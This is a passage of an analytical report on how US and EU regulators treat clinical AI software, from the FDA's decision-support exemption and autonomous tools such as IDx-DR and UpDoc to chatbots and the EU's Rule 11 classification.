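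The FDA reviews neither product before doctors use it, so the result for patients is the same. But a developer that relies on enforcement discretion has less security, because the FDA can withdraw that policy by revising its guidance, while only Congress can repeal the exclusion. The FDA made the January revisions under a procedure that does not require it to ask for public comments first.

It is also unclear when the policy applies. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. If a program suggested only pneumonia for the breathless woman in the earlier example, who had a clot in her lung, the policy should not apply, because a clot was a reasonable possibility. But the single diagnosis would look justified until someone found the clot, so the policy is hardest to apply when the software is wrong.

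The condition fits risk scores even less well. A 12% risk of heart disease is not a recommendation, so it is hard to say what the "only appropriate option" would be.

### One tool in six versions

An imaginary tool helps a doctor diagnose a patient who has had painful joints for two months. It reads the doctor's notes and the blood test results, then lists rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and a viral infection as possible diagnoses. For each one, it shows the findings it used, the matching criteria from a published guideline and any missing tests. The table shows how the 2026 guidance applies to this tool and to five variations.

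| Version | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses from notes and shows the basis | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
| Names only rheumatoid arthritis | Device, but unenforced if the alternatives are highly improbable | Gives a specific diagnosis (criterion 3) |
| Also reads an X-ray of the patient's hands | The X-ray function is a device | Analyses a medical image (criterion 1) |
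| Sends an urgent alert that the patient may have sepsis | Device | Gives a specific output for a time-critical decision (criteria 3 and 4) |
| Lists diagnoses but hides how it reached them | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis (criterion 4) |
| Sends the list to the patient | Device | The user is not a health care professional (criterion 3) |

The X-ray version would avoid this problem if a radiologist read the image and the tool used her written report, which counts as medical information. The diagnosis might be the same either way. Under the U.S. Code, a product can combine device and non-device functions, so adding an X-ray reader would not turn the note-reading function into a device. The FDA could still examine how the note-reading function affects the X-ray reader.

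The exemption depends partly on the kind of data the software uses, which is only loosely related to how easily a clinician can catch its mistakes. Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy is regulated as a device, while software that produces a written diagnosis can be exempt, even though a written diagnosis usually takes longer to check. The FDA explains the distinction by saying that it has regulated image and signal software as devices for many years.

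The FDA's guidance lists software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician as an example of a medical device. The Epic Sepsis Model appears to fit that description. The example was in the guidance both before and after the 2026 revision, so the revision did not exempt such alerts.

As an example of a recommendation whose basis is hidden, the FDA describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the clinician has plenty of time. Despite the large training set, the software is still a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which information it uses from the patient's record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

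The tool's list of joint diseases is equally accurate whether it goes to a clinician or a patient. The FDA's definition of a health care professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to give care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists. A physical therapist would therefore count as a suitable reader of the list, but a patient who is a retired biochemist would not.

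How a developer describes a product can also affect its regulatory status. According to Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026), the FDA may infer a product's intended use from labels, advertising and other promotional claims. This approach is hard to apply to a tool like AI Consult, which covered both ordinary complaints and emergencies. If an American developer sold such a tool for routine care, clinicians would also see its advice during emergencies.

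### Whether clinicians review the basis

A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation may still not do so. Suppose a doctor would notice 80% of a tool's errors if she read its explanation every time, but she reads it for one patient in ten. She would catch 8% of the errors this way. If the developer improved the explanation until it exposed every error, she would catch 10%. If she instead read the original explanation for half of her patients, she would catch 40%.

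The fourth criterion mostly concerns the quality of the explanation, but the larger problem in this example is that the doctor seldom reads it.

Explanations of an AI's predictions may not help clinicians much. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) randomly assigned hospital clinicians in 13 states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. When the AI was biased, explanations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. The study used written vignettes rather than real patients, and an explanation of one prediction is only part of what the FDA recommends disclosing. But the result is consistent with the Pakistani trial of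 planted errors, and it is evidence against assuming that clinicians who can see an AI's reasoning will catch its mistakes.

In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, an editorial published with the study, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) warned that errors from automation bias were "likely to be further compounded by the usual time pressures faced by many clinicians" (quoted in AuntMinnieEurope). The FDA's test for the exemption considers whether a decision is urgent, as in responding to a stroke, but not whether the clinician is busy. Joint pain can wait for weeks, so software that makes recommendations about it can qualify, even though a doctor with ten minutes per patient may have no time to review them.

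Khera and colleagues also noted that automation bias may benefit patients where a model performs well. A doctor who follows good advice without checking it still gives good care, so this is a reasonable defence of accurate software, but a weaker one of the exemption. If patients are safe mainly because the software is accurate, someone should test its accuracy, and the four criteria do not require a developer to prove it.

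In an issue brief, AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes how the clinician becomes the final check on AI output, often with limited insight into how the system reached its conclusion. Myers and colleagues, as reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), similarly argue that expecting physicians to judge when to rely on AI gives them a disproportionate moral responsibility. They want health care organisations to take on more of the burden by helping physicians learn how and when to use AI.

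Omission errors are an even harder problem for the exemption. The fourth criterion entitles clinicians to review the basis of the software's recommendations, but when the software makes no recommendation, they have nothing to review. Drug interaction alerts are one of the FDA's standard examples of non-device software. When such alerts failed to appear in the Australian prescribing experiment, students usually missed the dangerous drug. Even excellent explanations of the alerts that did appear would not have helped them notice the missing one.

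The FDA could test the assumption behind the exemption more directly. Under the 2026 guidance, developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. These tests could include planted errors, some of them omitted recommendations, and measure how many clinicians catch them under a realistic workload. This would measure *d* before the software reached patients, but it would also make the exemption more expensive to obtain and might discourage developers of simple, useful tools.

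### The case for lighter rules

Other critics argue that the FDA already regulates more than Congress allowed. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson objects that the 2022 guidance added a test for time-critical decisions that is not in the statute. He argues that such additions restrict developers and the physicians who use their products to choose treatments. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) similarly describes the FDA's reading of the exemption as narrower than Congress intended. The law firm notes that the FDA abandoned an earlier approach based on whether software "drives" a clinical decision or "informs" it.

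The statute's wording strongly supports exempting software that gives a single recommendation. Congress excluded software that provides "recommendations to a health care professional", and a single recommendation fits that description. The 2022 rule could also encourage bad design. If only one antibiotic suited a patient, a developer might list inferior ones as well to avoid regulation, giving the doctor more to read and more ways to choose badly. The 2026 policy largely removes this incentive.

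The argument is weaker for urgent decisions. Congress required that the professional be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, and a doctor with 30 seconds to act may not have time to. Moving the urgency test to the fourth criterion gives the FDA's position a firmer basis in the statute.

A broader argument for the exemption rests on professional judgement. A doctor may consult a textbook, a colleague or a published guideline without the FDA's permission, and her licence certifies that she can weigh what she finds. If software only brings her the same information faster, it seems strange to regulate it more strictly than the book. This argument works well for a program that displays a guideline, but less well for one that combines hundreds of details into a ranking she could not reproduce, since she would be relying on how the program weighs those details as well as on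 her own judgement.

Delay can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is legitimate. If a tool would prevent 20 serious errors a month across a group of hospitals and cause five, delaying it for a one-year review would result in a net 180 more serious errors. If the tool would instead cause 20 and prevent five, the review would prevent a net 180, and without testing no one knows which kind of tool the hospitals have bought.

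### The basis of a language model's answer

The FDA's examples of an adequate explanation suit software that follows explicit rules. In one, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and reports any missing information. A doctor can follow the same steps and see whether she agrees.

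It is much less clear what a developer should disclose about a language model's answer. Suppose a model reads the notes on the patient with painful joints and ranks lupus first, citing her rash, a positive antibody test and a published guideline. The doctor can confirm that the patient has a rash and that the guideline exists, but this doesn't tell the doctor whether the model ranked lupus first for those reasons. The model generated the explanation the same way it generated the diagnosis, and a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached that diagnosis.

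Software could test part of the explanation by removing the rash from the notes and running the case again. If lupus still ranked first with the same confidence, the rash probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. Repeating this for every finding would be slow and could still miss the effects of findings in combination. The test also would not show whether lupus was the correct diagnosis.

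A developer may not know enough about the model in its product to make the disclosures the FDA recommends. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's concerns about generative AI, which includes language models. Many developers build their products on another company's model and have limited information about its training data or design. The products also accept open-ended questions, can give different answers to similar ones, and can make errors that look credible.

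Test results might help a doctor more than a description of the training data, because she could learn from them how often to expect an error. But doctors can ask a language model almost any question. Good results in 500 adults with joint pain would be little evidence of how well the model performs on a child with the same complaint, and the doctor might not realise that her patient fell outside the tests.

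The 2026 guidance leaves the legal position uncertain. The FDA lists AI and machine learning among the methods that developers can describe to satisfy the fourth criterion, so using AI does not by itself make software a device. However, the guidance does not identify any of its examples as a language model. In one example, software drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. The software stays regulated if it uses information that no one can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources.

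A model trained on text from across the internet might fail that test. A developer could respond that its tool bases each recommendation on named guidelines, which the doctor can read. The success of that argument probably depends on whether the FDA takes "basis" to mean the documents the tool cites or everything that influenced its answer.

According to Covington, the FDA has indicated that some functions that help with documentation are administrative support, which does not have to meet the four criteria, but the agency has not made clear how it views the full range of software that writes clinical notes. A program that transcribes a consultation seems administrative, but if it also fills in a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, it has given her advice, even if the developer sells it as a way to save typing.

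### Developments since January 2026

On 14 July the FDA asked the public how software excluded by the Cures Act affects patient safety. Mondaq reports that the agency asked about clinical decisions, alert fatigue and user training, with comments due by 13 August. The request suggests that the FDA lacks good evidence about products it cannot ordinarily regulate as devices. The comments could support an order bringing a dangerous product back under regulation, but they are a poor way to detect errors that clinicians have not noticed.

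In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA would assess risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The FDA also asked whether software for generalists carries different risks from software for specialists. A family doctor reviewing the software's advice may be unable to judge a recommendation that a rheumatologist would immediately recognise as wrong. The exemption does not distinguish between generalists and specialists.

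The paper does not change the four criteria. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper creates no new requirements, although the FDA intends to follow it with formal guidance. The article also describes two products that draft chest X-ray reports. The FDA gave both a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up the agency's review but does not permit their sale. Both products are devices because they analyse images, even though a radiologist reviews every report.

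By August the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. That total excludes non-device software, so it cannot be used to estimate how many language models already advise clinicians under the exemption. In its comments on the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to leave software that is not legally a device out of the new framework.

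Congress may change which software is exempt. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes the PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee. The bill would specify which AI products are overseen by the FDA and which by the federal office for health information technology. The committee says this would subject riskier tools to rigorous scrutiny and widen access to the others. It is taking comments until 1 December.

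Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These centres could test software on their own patients, which many smaller hospitals lack the staff to do. But the sepsis studies suggest that a tool validated at one hospital may need adjustment before another can use it safely.

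Drug law can also apply to software that is not a device. On 20 October the FDA issued final guidance on software that drug companies distribute for use with their prescription drugs. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) explains that the FDA treats what this software shows doctors or patients as drug labelling, whether or not the software is a device. A drug company that gives doctors a tool for choosing doses of its drug would therefore have to follow the labelling rules even if the tool met all four Cures Act criteria.

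No court appears to have ruled on the January guidance. Until one does, or Congress changes the statute, developers have to rely on the FDA's non-binding interpretation of what it means for a clinician to review the basis of a recommendation.

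## Medical AI that advises patients or acts without a clinician's review

Some medical software gives its output straight to patients, or acts on it, before a clinician reviews the case. The FDA has allowed a few such products onto the market within narrow limits, while general-purpose chatbots advise patients mostly outside device regulation. Comparing these products with AI that clinicians use gives some idea of what the clinician adds.

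### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness without timely treatment. A program called IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for this damage. In April 2018, the program became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

The evidence came from the trial of 900 people with diabetes mentioned earlier, which IDx, the developer, ran at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images and scans of the same eyes, and experts in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. Both methods gave a usable result for 819 patients. The software flagged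 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and 65 of the 621 who did not. The researchers had deliberately recruited patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and after adjusting for this they calculated the sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% given earlier. The sensitivity in these clinics was about ten percentage points lower than the 97% that a nearly identical version had reached on a laboratory set of images.

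According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software recommends either referral to an eye care professional or another screening in 12 months. An eye doctor therefore checks its positive results but not its negative ones. Based on the trial's figures, the doctor would see the 65 patients with false positives before anyone treated them, while the 25 patients with undetected disease would wait a year. The FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to find it. That reasoning would not apply to sepsis, which progresses much faster.

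Asking a clinician to recheck every negative result might help less than it seems. The experienced readers in the mammography experiment missed many of the cancers that the software had left unmarked.

### Limits on use and unreadable images

The FDA limited IDx-DR to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. It also required accuracy data from realistic conditions, a training programme for operators, and a plan specifying which software changes would need a new FDA review. These requirements don't apply to decision support that meets the four criteria of the Cures Act exemption. IDx photographed 24 patients ten times each, and for 23 of them the software gave the same answer every time it gave one.

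When a photograph is too poor to read, the software gives no diagnosis. It shows the operator whether the framing or the image quality is the problem so she can try again, and after repeated failures it recommends drops to widen the pupil. About a quarter of the patients needed the drops. Even so, 33 patients never got a result, and ten of them had the disease.

Under the FDA's labelling, clinics should retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye doctor. The reported sensitivity excludes these ten people, so the true figure depends on whether clinics follow that instruction. Screening finds 183 of 208 people with the disease (88%) if all ten reach an eye doctor, and 173 (83%) if none do.

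A specialist would also look for other diseases. In the trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. The developer had not designed it to find either condition, and the labelling warns that patients need a separate check for glaucoma. But a patient with a negative result may reasonably think her eyes are healthy.

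The software may well outperform many specialists at detecting retinopathy itself. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies covered different patients, so they suggest an advantage for the software but don't measure it.

### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

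UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it for prescription use in December 2025. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing or speaking, and the software calculates the next dose using the clinician's rules.

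The app changes the patient's insulin dose without anyone reviewing each change beforehand. A single change cannot exceed 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. The app may raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and may lower it daily. Repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

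The 20% limit applies to each step, not to the total. A patient who starts at 20 units and has four 20% increases in a row will be taking about 41 units, possibly within two weeks. The clinician's maximum dose is the limit that stops further increases, so she should choose it very carefully.

Under this arrangement, the clinician judges the plan instead of each individual decision. She can think about the plan without time pressure, and she does not have to spot errors in a stream of mostly correct advice. But she has to anticipate what might go wrong. Suppose a patient takes steroid tablets for two weeks. The tablets raise her blood glucose, so the app raises her insulin dose. When the patient stops the tablets, her glucose falls, and the higher dose may be dangerous until low readings or symptoms lead the app to reduce it. A clinician who knew about the steroids could have lowered the dose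 in advance, but the app's calculation does not include other drugs.

The FDA did not require a clinical trial of UpDoc, and the company's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed". The company submitted evidence on software testing, cybersecurity and usability instead. UpDoc reached the market through a procedure for products that are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which for UpDoc was an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. IDx-DR had no such predecessor, which largely explains why it needed a trial of 900 people. According to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA also approved several kinds of future change to UpDoc in advance, provided that the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

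A relevant trial tested a forerunner of the device. Digital Health Insights describes a 2023 paper in which the technology helped patients reach their best insulin dose sooner and control their glucose better than standard care did. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces this to a Stanford study that ended in December 2022, about a year before the company described a product built on language models.

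The consultancy infers that in the current product a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. This is a reasonable guess, but the FDA's public documents do not name any language model. If it is right, the model cannot generate a dose itself, but it could pass the wrong number to the calculator. For example, a patient might say that her reading was "one-sixteen" and the app might record 160. A reading of 116 mg/dL is within the usual target range of 80 to 130, whereas 160 would be a reason to raise her insulin. Someone would have to test how often such mistakes happen with different accents, in noisy rooms and when patients correct themselves mid-sentence.

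### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale that covers both ordinary decision support and products like UpDoc. The illustrative examples in the table do not come from the paper.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A program displays a treatment guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A program advises a doctor to consider sepsis |
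| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | A program drafts an antibiotic order, and a doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | UpDoc changes an insulin dose within a clinician's limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | A program revises a patient's treatment plan as her condition changes |

The most important steps on the scale are A2 and A3. From A2 upwards, the software prepares an action that is ready to carry out. A2 requires a clinician's explicit, informed approval for each case, but from A3 upwards the action goes ahead without it. Liu and Liu classify each task in its own workflow instead of giving a whole product one level. For example, UpDoc's dose changes would be A3, while the glucose history it shows the clinician would be A0.

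The word "informed" matters at A2 because if a doctor approves 50 drafted orders without reading them, the software is in practice working at A3 without the limits A3 would require. Neither the product's label nor the hospital's records would show this.

IDx-DR is harder to place on the scale because the level depends mainly on who authorises an action, and the software only produces a result. If a primary care doctor then decides on the referral, the task looks like A1, although she probably cannot interpret the photographs herself and has little basis for disagreeing with the result. A scale based on actions can therefore understate how much a clinician depends on a diagnosis she cannot check.

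Liu and Liu want each system to have a written record of what it may do and under what conditions, and an "autonomy safety case" that ties that permission to evidence from the place where the system is used. The hospital would reduce or suspend the permission if those conditions were no longer met. They do not claim that their examples prove any system safe, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels. There are competing scales, such as the one in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, which treats the move from advice to delegated action as the critical one.

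### Chatbots and wellness products

Under US law, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on its intended use. A company that sold a chatbot for diagnosing patients' chest pain would be selling a device and would have to satisfy the FDA, because the exemption for decision support covers only software for health care professionals. A company that sells the same model as an assistant for writing, programming and general questions usually is not selling a device, even though millions of people can ask the assistant about chest pain and could get identical advice.

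Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains that a separate legal exclusion covers software intended solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, updated the agency's policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), a wristband can now estimate blood pressure or oxygen levels as a wellness product if it is non-invasive and sold without clinical claims. If the numbers resemble those that doctors use, the maker should have evidence to support them.

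The wristband may also suggest that the wearer see a professional, but it is regulated as a medical device if that message names a disease, calls the reading abnormal or gives a clinical threshold. A wearer would be helped more by a message that her blood pressure suggests hypertension and that she should see a doctor this week than by a vague suggestion to consult someone, yet only the vague message avoids regulation. The rule makes sense if wristband readings are often wrong, because specific warnings would then frighten many healthy people. It makes less sense for an accurate wristband, because it gives the maker a reason to keep the warning vague.

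The FDA has not settled how it will treat patient-facing generative AI that counts as a device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks in its August discussion paper whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice any less directive. The agency is also considering how a conversation can drift from general information to telling the patient what to do. For example, a chatbot might explain what a beta blocker is and, ten messages later, advise the patient to skip tonight's tablet, a shift that testing single answers would miss.

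The paper also discusses evaluating such products somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. Mondaq describes two stages, in which a developer first tests the device's knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirms its performance under real or realistic conditions. This could suit a chatbot better than a fixed list of inputs, which cannot cover everything patients might ask. But a medical exam samples a doctor's knowledge on the assumption that someone who answers hard questions well can also answer easy ones, which is not reliably true of language models. The FDA also asks whether output for patients is inherently riskier than output for professionals. The main reason to think so, given in National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, is that a professional may be better able to recognise a questionable answer. Patients, providers and device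 companies sent the agency hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

### State rules

States license doctors, so they have more direct authority over software that appears to practise medicine. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes restrictions on therapy chatbots and on chatbots' use of professional titles. It also reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint on 1 May 2026, which the law firm calls the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

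Other states are testing looser rules. Some have regulatory sandboxes, which relax particular rules for a company during a supervised trial, and which permit AI-supported prescribing with defined human oversight. Utah has an AI sandbox. The law firm summarizes that states will let AI support care, and in some cases deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

Banning chatbots from posing as doctors prevents a deception, but it does not improve their advice. A chatbot that says it is a machine can still tell someone with a heart attack to rest. The harms alleged in recent lawsuits also had little to do with chatbots claiming to be doctors. In January 2026, families settled five cases alleging that chatbot conversations had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. According to their filings, the systems had no procedure for escalating to a clinician when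 a child expressed an intention to self-harm. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether this was true or whether such a procedure would have helped.

### How patients use AI advice

In an Oxford-led randomised study, Bean and colleagues found that people using language models did far worse than the models did alone. A model's good performance on medical questions therefore does not guarantee good advice for the public. A user may leave out an important symptom because she does not know that it matters, or she may receive the right diagnosis among several and settle on another. A clinician can prevent the first problem by asking questions, such as whether a patient's chest pain spreads to her arm.

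Physicians with GPT-4 also scored below the model working alone, so the gap between the models and their users is not evidence that patients would be safer with a clinician.

In a smaller experiment, *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 participants short descriptions of symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. Participants chose one and rated their confidence, then heard a recommendation in a human-like or machine-like voice and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose when the recommendation agreed with them but barely changed when it contradicted them.

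Agreement may be more dangerous than contradiction. Someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion may feel sure enough to stay at home if an app agrees. The experiment could not measure this because the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong. The 45.7% does not measure gullibility either, since changing one's mind after a contradiction may be sensible. Many participants were also the researchers' acquaintances and contacts.

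The voice made no significant difference, although participants clearly noticed it. This is some evidence that making an app sound less human would not make people more careful with its advice. It does not show what happens when a chatbot claims to be a doctor, which the states' rules on titles address.

Trained clinicians do not seem much more resistant to wrong advice. In the Swedish eardrum experiment, it overturned 54% of participants' initially correct diagnoses. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to judge which group is easier to sway. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI recommendations. This suggests that expertise helps, though non-specialists in such studies may still know far more than patients.

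No study appears to have given patients and clinicians the same tool and the same cases. Researchers could do this by giving several hundred people a scripted illness to act out. One group would consult a chatbot alone, a second would see a clinician who used the same chatbot, and a third would see a clinician without AI. The researchers would plant errors in some of the chatbot's answers and compare where and how urgently each person decided to seek care. The difference between the first two groups would show what the clinician added, and the planted errors would show how much of that came from catching mistakes rather than asking better questions.

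### The case for removing the clinician

Without software, many patients would not be examined. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%.

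Suppose 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs attention. If half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor, even one who never misses a case will find only about 120. If 90% have their eyes photographed during an ordinary clinic visit, software with a sensitivity of 87% will flag about 188. But if only half of those flagged then go to an eye doctor, about 94 will get the care they need, fewer than the 120 found without the software.

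Autonomous screening also saves specialists' time. In the trial, eye doctors would have needed to see about a third of the 852 patients whose disease status the experts had established. The software flagged 238 of these patients and gave no result for another 33.

A newer argument is based on accuracy. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes a 2026 *Nature* study of an autonomous system called MIRA. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases in simulated electronic health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians, a difference of about 30 cases.

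If results like this hold up, clinician review could make such a system worse. Under the model of review described earlier, a physician checking MIRA would reduce its errors only if she were more than seven times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one. The Kenyan clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, a ratio of less than two. That was a different task, but few of the experiments suggest that clinicians can reliably achieve a ratio of seven. Gupta also cites an analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone.

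A simulated record contains information that somebody has already collected, whereas a real patient arrives with a complaint and may forget to mention relevant details. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. MIRA was wrong in about 38 cases and the physicians in about 68, but MIRA's errors could include more that would be fatal. A better diagnosis also does not always help the patient. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians' diagnoses improved without a clear reduction in treatment failure.

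The success of IDx-DR does not transfer easily to a system like MIRA either. IDx-DR answers one question about one kind of photograph, gives no answer when the photograph is poor, and sends its positive cases to a specialist. A system that diagnoses any illness from a patient's record would need some equivalent of each safeguard. It is not obvious what the equivalent of an unreadable photograph would be in a set of medical notes, and the system would have to recognise that a crucial fact was missing.

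Taking the clinician out also removes a source of information about errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous eye screening improves speed and access but loses continual feedback from experts. A clinic could restore some of that feedback by sending a random sample of negative results to a specialist. Checking 5% of them would cost little and would eventually reveal a drop in sensitivity, but it would help few of the patients whom the software had missed.

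Gupta concludes that India should automate low-risk administration first and expand AI's clinical tasks only after testing them on Indian patients. He also warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. That warning is fair where a government might use cheap software as an excuse not to train or pay clinicians. It is harder to defend where no clinician will be available, since withholding a well-tested tool would leave those patients without care.

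Someone also has to be liable for the software's mistakes. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an innovative but exceptional arrangement. A company can price that risk fairly easily when its software answers one question with a known error rate, but this would be much harder for a chatbot that patients can ask about anything.

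## Medical AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, software that suggests a diagnosis for a patient is generally a medical device, even if only doctors use it and they can review the basis of every suggestion. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 ranks software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. The AI Act of 2024 will also require developers to design medical AI so that people can oversee it effectively, but neither law specifies what share of the software's errors clinicians must catch.

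### Classification by harm

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. The manufacturer of a class I device can usually declare itself that the device meets the rules. For devices in class IIa or above, a notified body must first check the device or the manufacturer's procedures. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products.

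Rule 11, in an annex to the Regulation, classifies software. Software is at least class IIa if clinicians or patients use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is class IIa or IIb, and all other software is class I. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the monitoring category is only for software that just monitors, since most monitoring software also informs decisions.

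Read literally, Rule 11 would put a lot of software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious illness could be fatal. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of national representatives, takes a more lenient approach in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). According to RAPS, the guidance bases the class on both the patient's condition and how important the software's information is to the decision.

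| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The guidance puts one example of software for diagnosing cancer in class III. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means.

The right-hand column is the closest the guidance comes to assigning software a lower class because a clinician reviews its output. Software that only informs a decision about a critically ill patient is two classes lower than software that makes the diagnosis, though a notified body must still be involved. The weakness of this distinction is that it depends on how the manufacturer intends the software to be used, and a tired doctor may use it differently.

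OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) notes that classification depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software does, rather than on how it works. Under Rule 11, a program that reads X-rays and one that reads doctors' notes belong in the same class if they support the same decision. The American exemption, by contrast, excludes software that reads images.

### One tool for a doctor and for a patient

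The imaginary tool for painful joints, which lists rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and a viral infection as possible diagnoses, can be exempt in the United States if only clinicians use it. Under Rule 11 it is at least class IIa, because doctors use its list to reach a diagnosis. Missed rheumatoid arthritis can permanently damage the joints, so the rule's wording could even support class III. Under the guidance, the tool is class IIa, because the condition is probably serious but not critical, and a list that helps the doctor narrow down the possibilities drives care without making the diagnosis. If the tool named only rheumatoid arthritis, it would probably be class IIb.

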